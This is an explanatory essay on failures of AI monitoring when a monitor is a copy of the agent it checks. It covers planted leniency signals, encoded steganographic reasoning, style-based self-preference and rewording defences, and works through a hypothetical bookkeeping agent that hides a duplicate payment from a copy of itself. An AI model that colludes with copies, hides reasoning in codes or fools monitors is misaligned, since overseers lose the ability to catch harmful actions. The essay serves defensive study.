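In the first, the researchers kept the position the same and changed the author, putting another model's patch into the judge's own previous turn. The AUROC remained at 0.99, so appearing in the judge's turn was not enough to distort the ratings of these patches. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. This part of their evidence comes closest to input-feature collusion, because only a feature of the patch itself could have made the difference. However, some models were also lenient towards risky computer actions that they hadn't generated.

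In the second comparison, the model still rated its own patches, but each was presented as outside material in a new conversation. Its ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, so any familiar features in the patches did almost no damage to the ranking. This is reassuring about the copy reading the agent's note, but not conclusive, because AUROC can't reveal whether a judge is equally generous to all its own patches. A patch that fails a test is also an ordinary mistake, and a monitor inclined to protect its own model might be lenient only about something more serious.

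The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the third claim. Models can become more lenient towards work they take to be their own, particularly after training or when the work appears in their own turns of the conversation. It is much less clear whether recognising their own style in a new conversation also makes them more lenient.

### Leniency for the producer's sake

Leniency of this kind is a bias rather than collusion unless the monitor has noticed the harm and keeps quiet about it to benefit the producer. Khullar and colleagues think the effect they found is unlikely to have the same causes as collusion between scheming models. They compare it to people's tendency to defend a course of action because they have already chosen it. A model that has just offered a patch as the solution has in effect taken the position that the patch works. They warn that showing a model isn't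 scheming doesn't rule out such failures.

The trained judges' preferences also look more like a learned habit than an attempt to protect copies of themselves. GPT-OSS 20B came to rank Qwen's answers higher because training had taught it to claim them as its own. A judge trying to protect copies of itself would have had no reason to favour a different model's answers.

Showing a protective purpose would take a different kind of experiment, because scores and rankings don't reveal whether a judge noticed a fault and withheld it. A developer could ask the copy a neutral question about the note, such as whether the two invoices list the same delivery. If it answers correctly and still scores the payment 2 out of 10, it had the information it needed for a warning. The developer could then remove the benefit to the agent, much as Ward and colleagues' test for intention removes the reason for an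 action. For example, the developer could give the copy good evidence that the company has already retired the agent and cancelled the payment. Leniency meant to protect the agent should then disappear, because there is nothing left to protect, while a plain bias should remain.

Even this pair of results could be misread. A monitor may give the payment a low score because it thinks a duplicate is harmless once the bank has cancelled it, or because it never connected the answer about the delivery with the question about suspicion. The developer would have to repeat the test with another model's notes to see whether the copy changes its scores only for its own notes.

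A 2026 study of untrusted monitoring found that a monitor that aims to collude can do so just by recognising its own text. The claim that today's monitors have this aim remains unsupported, since every effect in this section has a plausible explanation without it.

### When a recognisable style becomes a signal

Developers sometimes train a model using its own verdicts, or another model's, as the reward. Pombal and colleagues warn that self-preference can then create a feedback loop, in which a model learns to satisfy its own preferences instead of getting better at the task.

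Suppose the company trains the bookkeeping agent this way, with the copy's scores as the reward. The copy gives slightly higher scores to notes it recognises, and one thing it recognises is the opening "Checked against the ledger". Training raises the share of the agent's notes that begin this way from 10% to 60%. This happens because notes with that opening receive slightly higher rewards, without the agent working out any strategy.

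To find out how much of the increase is due to the copy's leniency, the company could train a second agent with a reviewer that is equally good but unaffected by authorship. If 25% of the second agent's notes had the opening, training in general would account for 15 percentage points of the increase, and the copy's response to the opening would account for the other 35. On Maynard-Smith and Harper's definition, a signal exists because of its effect on a receiver, so the opening, which began as a cue, would have become a signal to the extent of those 35 points. The distinction applies to the agent's trained habit, because nobody could tell whether the opening of a single note belonged to the 35 points or would have been there anyway.

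The opening can raise the reviewer's scores without being a *planted* signal, because clear writing also earns better scores. If the copy gives a higher score because the opening shows where to find the figures, the agent has learned to write more useful notes. The opening counts as a request for leniency only if it raises scores without helping anyone judge the payment. One sign would be that it raises scores as much for wrong payments as for correct ones, even when the agent never looked at the ledger.

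The reviewer's history also matters, because the definition covers how the receiver came to respond as it does. If the company never retrains the copy, the agent is only exploiting a bias the copy already had. If each new reviewer starts from the latest version of the agent, the opening and the leniency towards it can grow together. The loop could start by accident if the copy learned to recognise the agent's notes through training on a related task.

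The agent added the odd phrase to a payment it knew to be wrong, but it uses the opening, which arose through training, on most of its notes. The opening can therefore lead the monitor to excuse a mistake that the agent doesn't know it has made. Because the opening is so common, checking whether it appears mainly on wrong payments would reveal nothing. Testing whether the monitor still misses the mistake when the producer is hiding nothing wouldn't help either, because it would still miss it. A developer would need the history of the training, including whose verdicts supplied the reward.

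## Which tests and defences fit which problem

A company that discovers the payment for invoice 311 knows only that the copy gave a bad payment a low score. Before changing anything, it needs an experiment that distinguishes between a planted signal, encoded reasoning and input-feature collusion, because a defence against one can be useless against another.

### An experiment with three factors

The experiment uses several hundred wrong payments and varies three things:

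- **The monitor** is either a copy of the agent or an equally able model from another company.
- **The text** is either the agent's original note or a version that a separate model has reworded.
- **The occasion to signal** is either present or absent. When it is present, the agent knows that a copy will review the payment and that it gains if the payment goes through. When it is absent, the agent has good evidence that the payment will go through whatever the note contains.

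This makes eight conditions. The miss rates below are invented, on the assumption that an honest monitor misses 20% of wrong payments when the notes are in plain words.

| Monitor | Text | Occasion to signal | Planted signal | Encoded reasoning | Input-feature collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Original | Yes | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Copy | Original | No | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Copy | Reworded | Yes | 25% | 80% | 30% |
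| Copy | Reworded | No | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Other model | Original | Yes | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Other model | Original | No | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Other model | Reworded | Yes | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Other model | Reworded | No | 20% | 80% | 20% |

With a planted signal, the miss rate rises sharply only when the copy reads the original text and the agent had an occasion to signal. With input-feature collusion, the occasion makes no difference because the agent's style is always present. Rewording the text removes some of that style and makes the copy less lenient. Both monitors fail against encoded reasoning. The figures assume that the agent writes in code out of habit. If it used code only when it had something to hide, the miss rate would drop to 20% without an occasion, but the two monitors would still miss the same share of payments.

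A developer can reduce the planted-signal column to one number. It measures how much more the occasion raises the copy's miss rate than the other model's, and how much of that difference rewording removes:

[(60 − 20) − (20 − 20)] − [(25 − 20) − (20 − 20)] = 35 percentage points

The same calculation gives zero for the other two columns. Subtracting the other model's results is useful because an agent with something to gain may also argue more persuasively, which would sway both monitors. The experiment needs many wrong payments because the final number combines eight uncertain rates. Its 95% interval would run from about 23 to 47 points with 400 separate payments in each condition, and from about 2 to 68 points with 50.

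A miss rate of 80% everywhere could also mean that the payments are hard to judge. To check, the developer has the agent continue its own work from the reworded notes. Suppose it gets suppliers' monthly totals right 95% of the time from its original notes and 60% from the reworded ones, while an agent that reasons in plain words drops only from 95% to 94%. The first agent was then relying on something in the original wording beyond its plain meaning, which points to a code.

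Both monitors also need thresholds that produce the same false-alarm rate, and the developer should set them using correct notes by an unrelated model. If the copy scores all the agent's notes two points too low, and the developer sets the copy's threshold using the agent's correct notes, the threshold will drop by two points and hide the leniency. In everyday use, setting the threshold this way would be a simple remedy, but only for leniency that affects good and bad work equally. Khullar and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own code rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, and changing the threshold cannot correct that difference.

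### What the experiment leaves open

A copy that shares the agent's misunderstandings produces almost the same pattern as input-feature collusion. It misses errors more often than the other model does, with or without an occasion. Rewording helps separate the two because it changes the style but keeps the mistaken argument. If the cause is a shared misunderstanding, the copy's miss rate should stay at 50%. However, a recognisable order of checks would also survive rewording. The neutral question about the delivery can then help show whether the copy could see the error.

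A signal that training has turned into a habit looks like input-feature collusion too, and only the training history can settle that case.

The other company's model might also respond to the signal, perhaps because it trained on text from the agent's model. Both monitors would then miss more payments when there was an occasion for concealment, and the same would happen if the agent used a code only for concealment. Rewording the notes can distinguish the two cases. It removes the signal phrase, so the miss rate falls again, but a coded note still omits the duplicate after rewording, so the miss rate stays high.

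The agent also has to believe what the developer tells it. If it doubts that the payment will go through regardless, it may keep signalling even in the condition meant to remove its reason to signal. If it suspects a test, it may not signal at all. Finding a clear difference between the conditions is therefore stronger evidence than finding none.

### Why fixed test items can overrate a monitor

Testing a monitor on a stored collection of harmful actions by people or other models takes less work, but such a collection contains none of the agent's signals or private shorthand and little of its style. In the invented example, a developer who tested a copy of the agent this way would measure a miss rate of about 20%, even though the copy misses 50 or 60% of the agent's wrong payments in use.

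Khullar and colleagues found a gap of this kind for code. When patches appeared in a monitor's own turn of the conversation, the monitor rated another model's patches almost perfectly but did worse on its own. They warn that a developer who relies on the result for another model's patches may choose a threshold that catches fewer faults in deployment than intended.

The remedy is to test the monitor on fresh output from the producer it will check, presented as it will be in use. It is hard to find enough bad examples, because a well-behaved producer rarely does serious harm. Khullar and colleagues got some of theirs from models that had followed unsafe instructions, but such a model may write differently from one that does harm in pursuit of its own goals. They acknowledge that their study of naturally occurring misbehaviour was limited. Fixed items are still useful for comparing two versions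 of a monitor, since both are tested on the same items.

### Rewording what the monitor reads

Rewording could help with all three problems, because it can delete an odd phrase, mask a familiar style or disrupt a code. It takes one extra model call per note, and the developer doesn't need to know what to remove. How well it works depends on where the information is in the text.

Anwar and colleagues measured this with the six codes they had planted in loan summaries, two each in the layout, the wording and the meaning. They had 1,000 summaries per code reworded in two ways, and checked how often a model trained on the code could still infer the bank's decision. The mild instruction, adapted from Anthropic's test, was to use standard style without losing detail. The strong one was to disrupt every channel possible while preserving the content.

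| Where the code was | Correct decisions from the original | After mild rewording | After strong rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Mild rewording fully removed only one of the six codes, reducing accuracy to about the 50% expected from guessing. The codes carried by the text's meaning survived even strong rewording. This is hard to avoid, because a rewriter that preserves the meaning also preserves those codes.

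Strong rewording also damaged the content. A model that compared samples of the texts found the content intact in 97% of cases after mild rewording and 84% after strong rewording. In one case, the rewriter turned annual expenses into monthly ones. The researchers also reworded 2,000 summaries that contained no code and gave them to a model trained to make ordinary loan decisions. After strong rewording, its accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications the bank had rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on those it had accepted. Vague phrases had replaced some of the figures that counted against an applicant. A payment monitor could lose accuracy in the same way if "£4,800" became "nearly £5,000", since the exact amount helps to show that two invoices match.

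These results come from codes that the researchers trained into a model. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that codes that arise on their own may be less sharply defined and easier to break. A loan summary also allows more choice in what to include and how to present it than a mathematical calculation does.

Familiar style is just as hard to remove completely. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced judges' preference for their own answers, but the preference recovered when they neutralised the differences in style more fully. They conclude that models can recognise and favour their own text at several levels of meaning. Alternatively, a judge may pay more attention to the content once the style is gone, and agree with claims it would have made itself. Either way, rewording alone can't guarantee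 that a copy will judge the agent's notes impartially.

### Training the rewriter to translate

A rewriter can also make a code readable instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to reword the four-codeword reasoning from their coin puzzle. They rewarded the model for closing the steganographic gap and penalised it if the reader with the code changed its answer.

| Rewording | Gain for the reader with the code | Gain for the reader without it | Normalised gap |
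|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 points | 4 points | 0.93 |
| Rewriter trained without the gap reward | 51 points | 5 points | 0.91 |
| Rewriter trained to close the gap | 51 points | 48 points | 0.06 |

The penalty kept the rewriter from earning its reward by ruining the text for both readers. The rewriter had to close the gap by bringing the outsider up to the insider's level, so the producer kept its performance and the monitor could follow the reasoning.

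This is the most promising result for any kind of rewording against encoded reasoning, but it comes from one puzzle with four codewords. Training the rewriter also requires a question with known answers and access to both readers. A rewriter trained on duplicate invoices might leave a different hidden fact in place.

The rewriter would not automatically help with planted signals, where the question about the duplicate shows no gap to close. If the developer trained it on the request for leniency, it might translate the odd phrase into a plain request. An honest monitor could then report the request, but a copy disposed to comply would still comply. The rewriter would not help with input-feature collusion, because there is no message to translate.

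### Rewording during training

The rewriter described so far works on finished notes. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses using one while the producer is being trained. A separate model, which the training doesn't change, rewrites the reasoning before the producer continues from it. If the rewriter garbles a private code, the producer becomes less accurate, so training favours reasoning that the rewriter can understand.

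The risk is that training instead favours codes that survive this rewriter. The roadmap cites a 2024 experiment in which two models still communicated after being trained against a rewriter meant to suppress their hidden messages. The roadmap proposes switching to a very different rewriter once the model is in service, since a code adapted to the first may fail with the second. If the producer performs just as well with the new rewriter, that gives some confidence that it isn't relying on a code, but the earlier results for codes carried in a text's meaning show why this confidence should be limited.

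Anwar and colleagues describe a related 2025 method, tandem training. During the producer's training, a weaker model occasionally writes part of the reasoning, so the producer does well only if the weaker model can continue its reasoning. The producer lost some performance but remained more accurate than the weaker model. Both methods target encoded reasoning, but neither discourages a monitor from favouring text it recognises.

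One objection to rewording a producer's reasoning is that the producer may notice and change its behaviour. In June 2026, Napa and colleagues tested whether four open models notice changes to their reasoning: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen model. They altered half of the reasoning texts, for instance by paraphrasing them, replacing them with another model's reasoning or deleting the second half. Without a warning that the texts might have been changed, the models did no better than guessing at whether they had been. With a warning they did only slightly better, and often not by a statistically significant margin.

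When told that someone had paraphrased one step, the models picked the right step only a few per cent of the time. They found an irrelevant extra step more often, between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. The objection is therefore weak for careful rewording of these models' reasoning, but stronger for clumsy rewording that inserts something out of place. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading closed models because outsiders can't insert altered reasoning into them. Their method also depends on models reporting what they notice, so it could miss a model that noticed a change but didn't report it.

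### Using a monitor from another family

The most direct defence against both planted signals and input-feature collusion is to replace a monitor that is a copy of the agent with a model from another company. An unrelated model probably doesn't share the agent's private conventions, and it didn't write the agent's prose. A smaller model from the same company is a poorer choice because models also favour text from related systems, according to a 2025 study cited by Khullar and colleagues.

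Replacing a copy of the producer with an unrelated model as the monitor does little against encoded reasoning and may make the problem worse. In the letter-pair cipher experiment, models related to the producer recovered more of the hidden detail than GPT-5 models did, though refusals may explain part of the difference. A company worried about all three problems therefore has a reason to keep the copy as a second monitor.

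The drawbacks of using an unrelated model as the monitor depend on what is available. The best unrelated model may be weaker than the producer, the company may have to send private records to another supplier, and the new monitor must process the whole conversation from the beginning.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that this becomes more common as models become more capable. Suppose the copy and the other model each miss 20% of wrong payments, and the company stops a payment if either one flags it. The share that gets past both is

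P(both miss) = P(copy misses) × P(other misses, given that the copy missed)

If the copy and the other model make independent mistakes, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful payments. If the other model misses half of the payments that the copy misses, both miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The second monitor still halves the miss rate, but a company that assumed independence would get two and a half times as many misses as it expected. False alarms also rise. If each monitor independently flags 3% of 990 harmless payments, staff must review about 59 of them instead of 30.

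A developer can estimate the overlap by giving both monitors the same wrong payments and counting those that both miss. The sample should include mistakes the agent itself made, because errors that people inserted may be easy for every model to catch.

### A fresh conversation

Khullar and colleagues describe the failures they found from self-attribution bias as relatively easy to avoid by moving the transcript and the action into a new conversation. For models rating their own patches, this restored an almost perfect AUROC. The main drawback is the extra computation.

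A fresh conversation offers partial protection against planted signals because it rules out only those agreed earlier in the session. It offers little protection against input-feature collusion because the producer's style is still present in the text.

Encoded reasoning can be harder to detect when the monitor starts without the earlier conversation. An honest copy that could read the bookkeeping agent's earlier messages might have learned the code from them and reported the duplicate. One compromise is to give the monitor the full transcript as outside material in a new conversation. The monitor then has the evidence, including what the user permitted, without appearing to have written it. But the transcript would also contain any agreed signal, so the developer has to decide whether exposing the monitor to a signal is a greater risk than missing encoded reasoning.

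### More time to read

A monitor can sometimes work out a code if it thinks for longer. Anwar and colleagues gave two Qwen models the coin-puzzle reasoning that used two codewords. Whenever a model was about to stop thinking, they added the word "Wait" until it had used a set number of tokens. The steganographic gap shrank as that number grew. The models also stated the meaning of the codewords more often in their reasoning, which suggests that they were decoding the text rather than just guessing better. Two codewords for the two sides of a coin are an easy case, and a code with many words or changing meanings would presumably take much longer to work out.

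Extra reasoning time is far less useful against leniency. It had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias, though Khullar and colleagues saw the bias weaken in some cases, perhaps because the long reasoning separated the model from its earlier action. If a monitor would comply with a planted signal, extra time would give it more opportunity to find that signal.

Developers can also spend the extra computation on the producer. OpenAI reported in 2025 that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". These results predate the decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

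OpenAI found that asking the producer follow-up questions, and monitoring the reasoning behind its replies, further improved monitoring. A separate monitor still makes the judgement in this method, so the result is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models are lenient when a follow-up question asks them to judge their own work.

For codes that look strange, it may be enough for the monitor to flag any reasoning it can't follow. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* reports that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier work had shown a model reasoning step by step inside text that looks like an innocent answer to something else. This rule would therefore catch many of the codes researchers have produced so far. It would also raise false alarms on harmless oddities, such as a word like "lantern" used as a verbal tic.

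### Changing the monitor's internal activity

A developer with access to the monitor's neural network can try to remove its self-preference directly. In *Breaking the Mirror* (September 2025), Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each summarise 1,000 news articles, then asked Llama which summary of each article was better. Three models from other families voted on the same pairs. If Llama chose its own summary and the panel preferred the other, the researchers counted the choice as unjustified self-preference.

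Adding a steering vector to the network was intended to reduce self-preference, and three of the four reported vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified choices. Retraining the model on examples of good and bad choices reversed 49%, and adding a reminder about the bias to the prompt reversed none.

The steering also overturned correct verdicts. When Llama was not told who wrote the summaries, one vector reversed 97% of its unjustified choices, but also 87% of the choices in which it had rightly preferred its own summary. The vector apparently pushed Llama towards the other model's text regardless of quality. Another vector reversed about half of Llama's correct choices, whichever summary it had chosen.

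Suppose there are 100 cases each of unjustified self-preference, justified self-preference and correct preference for the other summary. Llama then starts with 200 correct choices out of 300.

| Change to the judge | Unjustified choices corrected (of 100) | Correct choices of its own text kept (of 100) | Correct choices of the other text kept (of 100) | Total correct (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
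| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Vector that favours the other text | 97 | 13 | 77 | 187 |
| Vector that reverses about half of the correct choices | 97 | 53 | 50 | 200 |
| Retraining | 49 | 89 | 92 | 230 |

Retraining did best by this count, although it corrected only half of the unjustified choices. The totals would differ with another mix of cases, but a monitor that reverses good verdicts this often isn't ready for use.

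The method addresses only a model's preference for its own text, so it is relevant to input-feature collusion. It wouldn't let a monitor decode encoded reasoning, and Barzdukas and colleagues didn't test it on planted signals. They used one small model that compared pairs of summaries, whereas a payment monitor usually scores one note at a time.

### Reading a code from the producer's internal activity

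Developers can instead examine the network that produced the text. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (December 2025), Fang and Marks trained a large open reasoning model to write its reasoning in Rot13, a letter-shifting cipher, while still answering in English. They reported that they could recover much of the reasoning without using the key.

Fang and Marks mainly used the logit lens, which converts the activity partway through the network into the word the model would produce if the network stopped there. When the model was about to write a word in Rot13, the logit lens often showed the English word at intermediate layers, with the best match around layer 58. Fang and Marks collected these words, removed repetitions and had a small model turn them into readable English. A larger model then compared the result with the true reasoning.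 Keeping only the words the logit lens identified with high confidence improved the reconstruction significantly.

This is good evidence that unreadable text can leave readable traces inside a network, but the test conditions favoured success. The 50 questions were short puzzles, such as naming the capital of the state where a famous person was born. Fang and Marks also made the model by lightly retraining one that reasoned in English, so its internal activity may have stayed close to English. They warn that a code that develops in ordinary training may be more complex and may not correspond neatly to English words.

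Decoding defends only against encoded reasoning. It reads the producer's internal activity, so it can't reveal why a monitor withheld a warning. A company that rents a model over the internet normally can't use decoding because it has no access to that activity.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Preventing a code from forming is better than decoding it later. Penalties on a model's reasoning can teach the model to disguise it, as in the experiments by Skaf and colleagues. One precaution is therefore to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders, often language models themselves, that score a producer's work during training.

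*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a model learns not to show misbehaviour in outputs that a grader scores, but reasoning that nobody scores directly may still contain what the outputs conceal, such as an intent to misbehave. Developers who want to use the reasoning for monitoring therefore have to give up using rewards to make it tidy, pleasant or free of bad plans.

Developers can break the rule against grading the chain of thought by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had read the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis after discussions with staff at both organisations. OpenAI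 addressed the same risk in September 2026, when it denied that direct training on the reasoning had made GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor. One company's accident isn't enough to establish how much grading is safe, but it shows that developers have to check what their graders receive.

Even perfect separation removes only one cause of encoded reasoning. Training that rewards only the final answer can still let the wording drift, as may have happened with o3. Graders also still score the producer's outputs, and if a grader scores outputs more leniently when they contain a familiar opening or an odd phrase, training can reinforce those features. The rule therefore offers little protection against planted signals or input-feature collusion outside the chain of thought.

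### Choosing a test and a defence

A company that doesn't know which problem it has could start by adding an unrelated monitor that works in a new conversation. This addresses both planted signals and input-feature collusion without changing the agent. The payments on which the two monitors disagree are good candidates for the three-factor experiment. Encoded reasoning needs separate work, because the two monitors may agree and both be wrong.

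| Problem | Most informative test | Defence with the best support | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | Compare the copy's misses with and without an occasion to signal | An unrelated monitor, with rewording as a supplement | A signal that has become a habit, or one that the other monitor also follows |
| Encoded reasoning | Have the producer continue from reworded notes, and compare what it and a sentinel gain from the originals | No grading of the reasoning in training, and a rewriter trained to close the steganographic gap | A code that survives rewording, or one that matters only for a question nobody asked |
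| Input-feature collusion | Compare the copy with an unrelated monitor on fresh notes written without an occasion to signal | An unrelated monitor | Mistakes that the copy shares with the producer, which look the same |
| Self-attribution bias | Show the monitor its own action in its own turn and in a new conversation | A new conversation | Leniency towards a style that the monitor still recognises |
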